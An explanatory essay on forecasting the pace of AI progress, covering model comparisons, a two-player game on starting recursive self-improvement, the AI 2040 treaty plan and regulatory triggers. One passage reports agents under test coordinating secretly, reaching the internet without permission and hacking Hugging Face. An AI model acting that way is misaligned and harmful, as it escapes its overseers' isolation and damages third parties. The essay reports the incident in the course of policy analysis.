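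Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the true value of r could be higher or lower. A modeller who publishes a single date from such inputs, without showing how much the date changes when the inputs do, gives readers less useful information than an author who states an assumed pace.

In the same paper, Chan and colleagues also extrapolate METR's time horizon. If it keeps doubling about every three months, AI will be able to complete projects of several months by mid-2028. They therefore assume the pace until AI can do long research projects, and model the feedback only for the period after full automation.

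### What each approach takes as given

Most approaches are mixtures of this kind. The table shows which quantities each one assumes and which it calculates.

| Approach | Compute | Investment | Human labour | Returns to research | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations | Assumed | Assumed | Not specified | Not specified | Written into each story |
| Cunningham and colleagues, basic model | Assumed | Left out | Assumed | Taken from past data | Left out |
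| Cunningham and colleagues, with economic loops | Calculated | Calculated | Assumed | Taken from past data | Left out |
| AI Futures Model | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | No deliberate slowdown |
| GATE | Calculated | Calculated | Assumed | Assumed | Left out |

Calculating more of these quantities doesn't necessarily make a model more accurate. GATE calculates investment, and its figure for 2025 was many times what companies actually spent. The AI Futures Model assumes investment instead, so it can at least start from real budgets. A quantity is worth calculating if it would change a lot during the scenario and researchers know roughly what drives it. Compute probably meets both conditions over ten years, but over one year it barely needs a model, because companies have already ordered most of the chips.

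None of the approaches calculates policy, even though people's decisions can change the pace within weeks.

### People react to what AI does

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training after incidents involving their models. Chan and colleagues describe the best-known incident. OpenAI had given about 1,200 agents tests to complete in isolation from one another, but the agents coordinated on a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

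Pauses like these form their own feedback loop, because more capable AI systems can cause more serious incidents, which lead companies to slow down. Competition has the opposite effect, since a company that sees a rival getting ahead has a reason to speed up. A forecasting model that includes only the technical feedback therefore leaves out some of what determines the pace, and it isn't obvious whether its estimate will be too fast or too slow.

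The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios include reactions that slow training and reactions that speed it up. In Diplomacy, an incident slows training. In Decentralised Mayhem, one of the endings of Plateau, developers respond to AI-driven cyberattacks in 2029 by training new models faster to defend against them. Both reactions are plausible. The Centre also considered a driver in which a leading company crosses one of its own safety thresholds without the required protections. It left this out of its nine main drivers, partly because it was unclear whether the company would stop or find a way to continue.

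### Two players and one button

Conitzer models the decision to start recursive self-improvement as a game between two players, who could be companies or countries. Starting gives a player a benefit of 1 but causes some expected damage to both. The result depends on how large that damage is and whether it doubles when both players start.

| Expected damage from one launch | If the risks add up | If two launches are no riskier than one |
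|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Both start, and both gain | Both start, and both gain |
| 0.75 | Both start, though both would be better off if neither did | Both start, and both gain a little |
| 1.5 | Neither starts | Either both start or neither does |

Conitzer works out four of these cases, and his formulas give the upper two in the right-hand column. The middle case on the left is a *Prisoner's Dilemma*, in which each player does better by starting, whatever the other does. The bottom case on the right is a *Stag Hunt*, in which each player prefers to hold back if the other does. If the other is going to start, the danger is there either way, so a player might as well take the benefit.

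Conitzer compares the Stag Hunt to two tenants who both like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one candle is enough to burn the house down, a tenant loses nothing by lighting candles when the other already does. It would be strange for two sensible people to end up both lighting candles, but they might do so out of habit if they had always burned tiny candles and the shops suddenly sold only huge ones. Conitzer suspects that AI developers are in a similar position, because each is used to the others pushing ahead.

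In a Stag Hunt, convincing evidence that a rival has held back is enough reason for a player to hold back too. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, that evidence makes no difference, so an agreement also needs penalties. The pace could therefore differ greatly between two worlds with the same technology, depending on what each side believes about the danger and its rival.

This game is much simpler than the real situation. The players are identical, neither has a head start, and they choose once. Conitzer concedes there may be no single moment when a player starts, though people could create one by agreeing on a red line. He also thinks nobody yet understands the risks of recursive self-improvement, so nobody can say with confidence which row of the table applies.

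### Choosing the pace by treaty

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* (July 2026) treats the pace as something governments can choose. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

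Daniel Kokotajlo explains the plan in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The two governments ban rapid intelligence explosions and make companies publish what happens in their research data centres. Countries use tradable compute permits to limit growth to one doubling a year. They pause in the mid-2030s, once AI outperforms top human experts, and can extend the pause for as long as AI remains unsafe. The economy still grows by about 85% a year in 2032–33, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid jobs. AI's capabilities rise slowly while its scope grows enormously, so slower AI progress doesn't guarantee a decade of slow change for everyone else.

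The year 2040 is a target, not a forecast. The authors give something like the plan a 5% to 20% chance of happening. A commenter on Zvi's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* who appears to be on the team gives the deal about a 50% chance of eventually collapsing or seriously weakening. The same person gives a secret project about a 10% chance of reaching top-expert AI undetected before 2040, because it would have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading laboratories had before the deal.

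Another commenter doubts that governments could control millions of expert-level AI systems for years, even if they watched closely. Semafor compares the political cooperation in the story to a fairy tale. Some of the critics Zvi cites think China would never accept a deal that kept it behind the United States. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would monitor AI companies but includes no procedure for making decisions. That is a serious gap, because someone has to decide when the pause ends.

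A failed slowdown could lead to a faster takeoff than no slowdown at all. Kokotajlo points out that countries would keep building data centres during the deal, so if it broke down, developers might race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute. If AI did all the research, research effort rose in step with compute and λ were 0.6, ten times the compute would make progress about four times as fast, and a hundred times the compute about 16 times as fast. To guard against this, the plan would make the new data centres easy to destroy. Each country would either give its rival a kill switch or build in a third country, where an attack would be less likely to start a war. That might work, but governments would have to make their most valuable industry vulnerable to a rival.

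Chan and colleagues propose smaller steps that governments could prepare now:

- Companies would report how much of their AI research AI does, how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide their research budgets.
- Independent auditors would check these reports, and some might work inside the companies.
- Regulators could limit how far capabilities may rise in a given period, or require safety measures before a company continues.
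- Data-centre operators would have a way to pause particular AI research jobs without shutting down everything else.

If regulators enforced a limit on capability gains, they would set the pace from outside, and scenario authors could reasonably assume it again instead of modelling it. But according to the paper, a badly designed power to impose such a limit could let a government slow down every company except its favourite.

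### Stating in advance when to change scenarios

One sensible compromise between assuming the pace and modeling it is to use triggers, as Sarma and colleagues recommend for policy. An author can write a scenario with an assumed pace, name the measurement that would show it to be out of date, and write the feedback scenario that planners should then switch to. Chan and colleagues also want governments to act on early signs, but they say that defining exactly when an intelligence explosion has begun is a problem for future work.

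The pace itself is the most direct trigger, but it comes late. Suppose the constant pace is 30 points a year and planners will switch if they measure more than 40. Each year's measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the pace really is constant, planners will switch by mistake about one year in six. If it is doubling, they will miss it in the first year more than a third of the time. Waiting for the second year's measurement would nearly eliminate the misses, but in the doubling run it would leave planners a year to act before AI had made a decade's progress.

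The strength of the feedback loop could give an earlier warning. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that research productivity rises 9% per index point. If that gain grew to 12%, still short of their 15% threshold, planners would have a reason to prepare even if the pace had barely changed. But outsiders can't measure the gain well until companies release more data, so the proposed reporting rules would help scenario authors as well as regulators.

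These weaknesses matter less if planners require stronger evidence for more disruptive responses. Weak evidence that the loop is strengthening is enough to justify more frequent reporting or a rehearsal of emergency plans. An order to stop research would need more, such as a faster pace on several measures at once. Planners also need a rule for switching back in case the acceleration turns out to be temporary.

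Forecasters need to write the feedback scenario before the trigger occurs, and it should include how companies and governments might respond. The scenario matters more for decisions that reach further ahead. A health ministry buying software for next year can safely assume a pace. If it is deciding how many doctors to train for 2036, it needs both the assumed-pace scenario and the feedback scenario, because if the pace doubles every year, AI will make the progress expected over a decade before the first of those students qualify.
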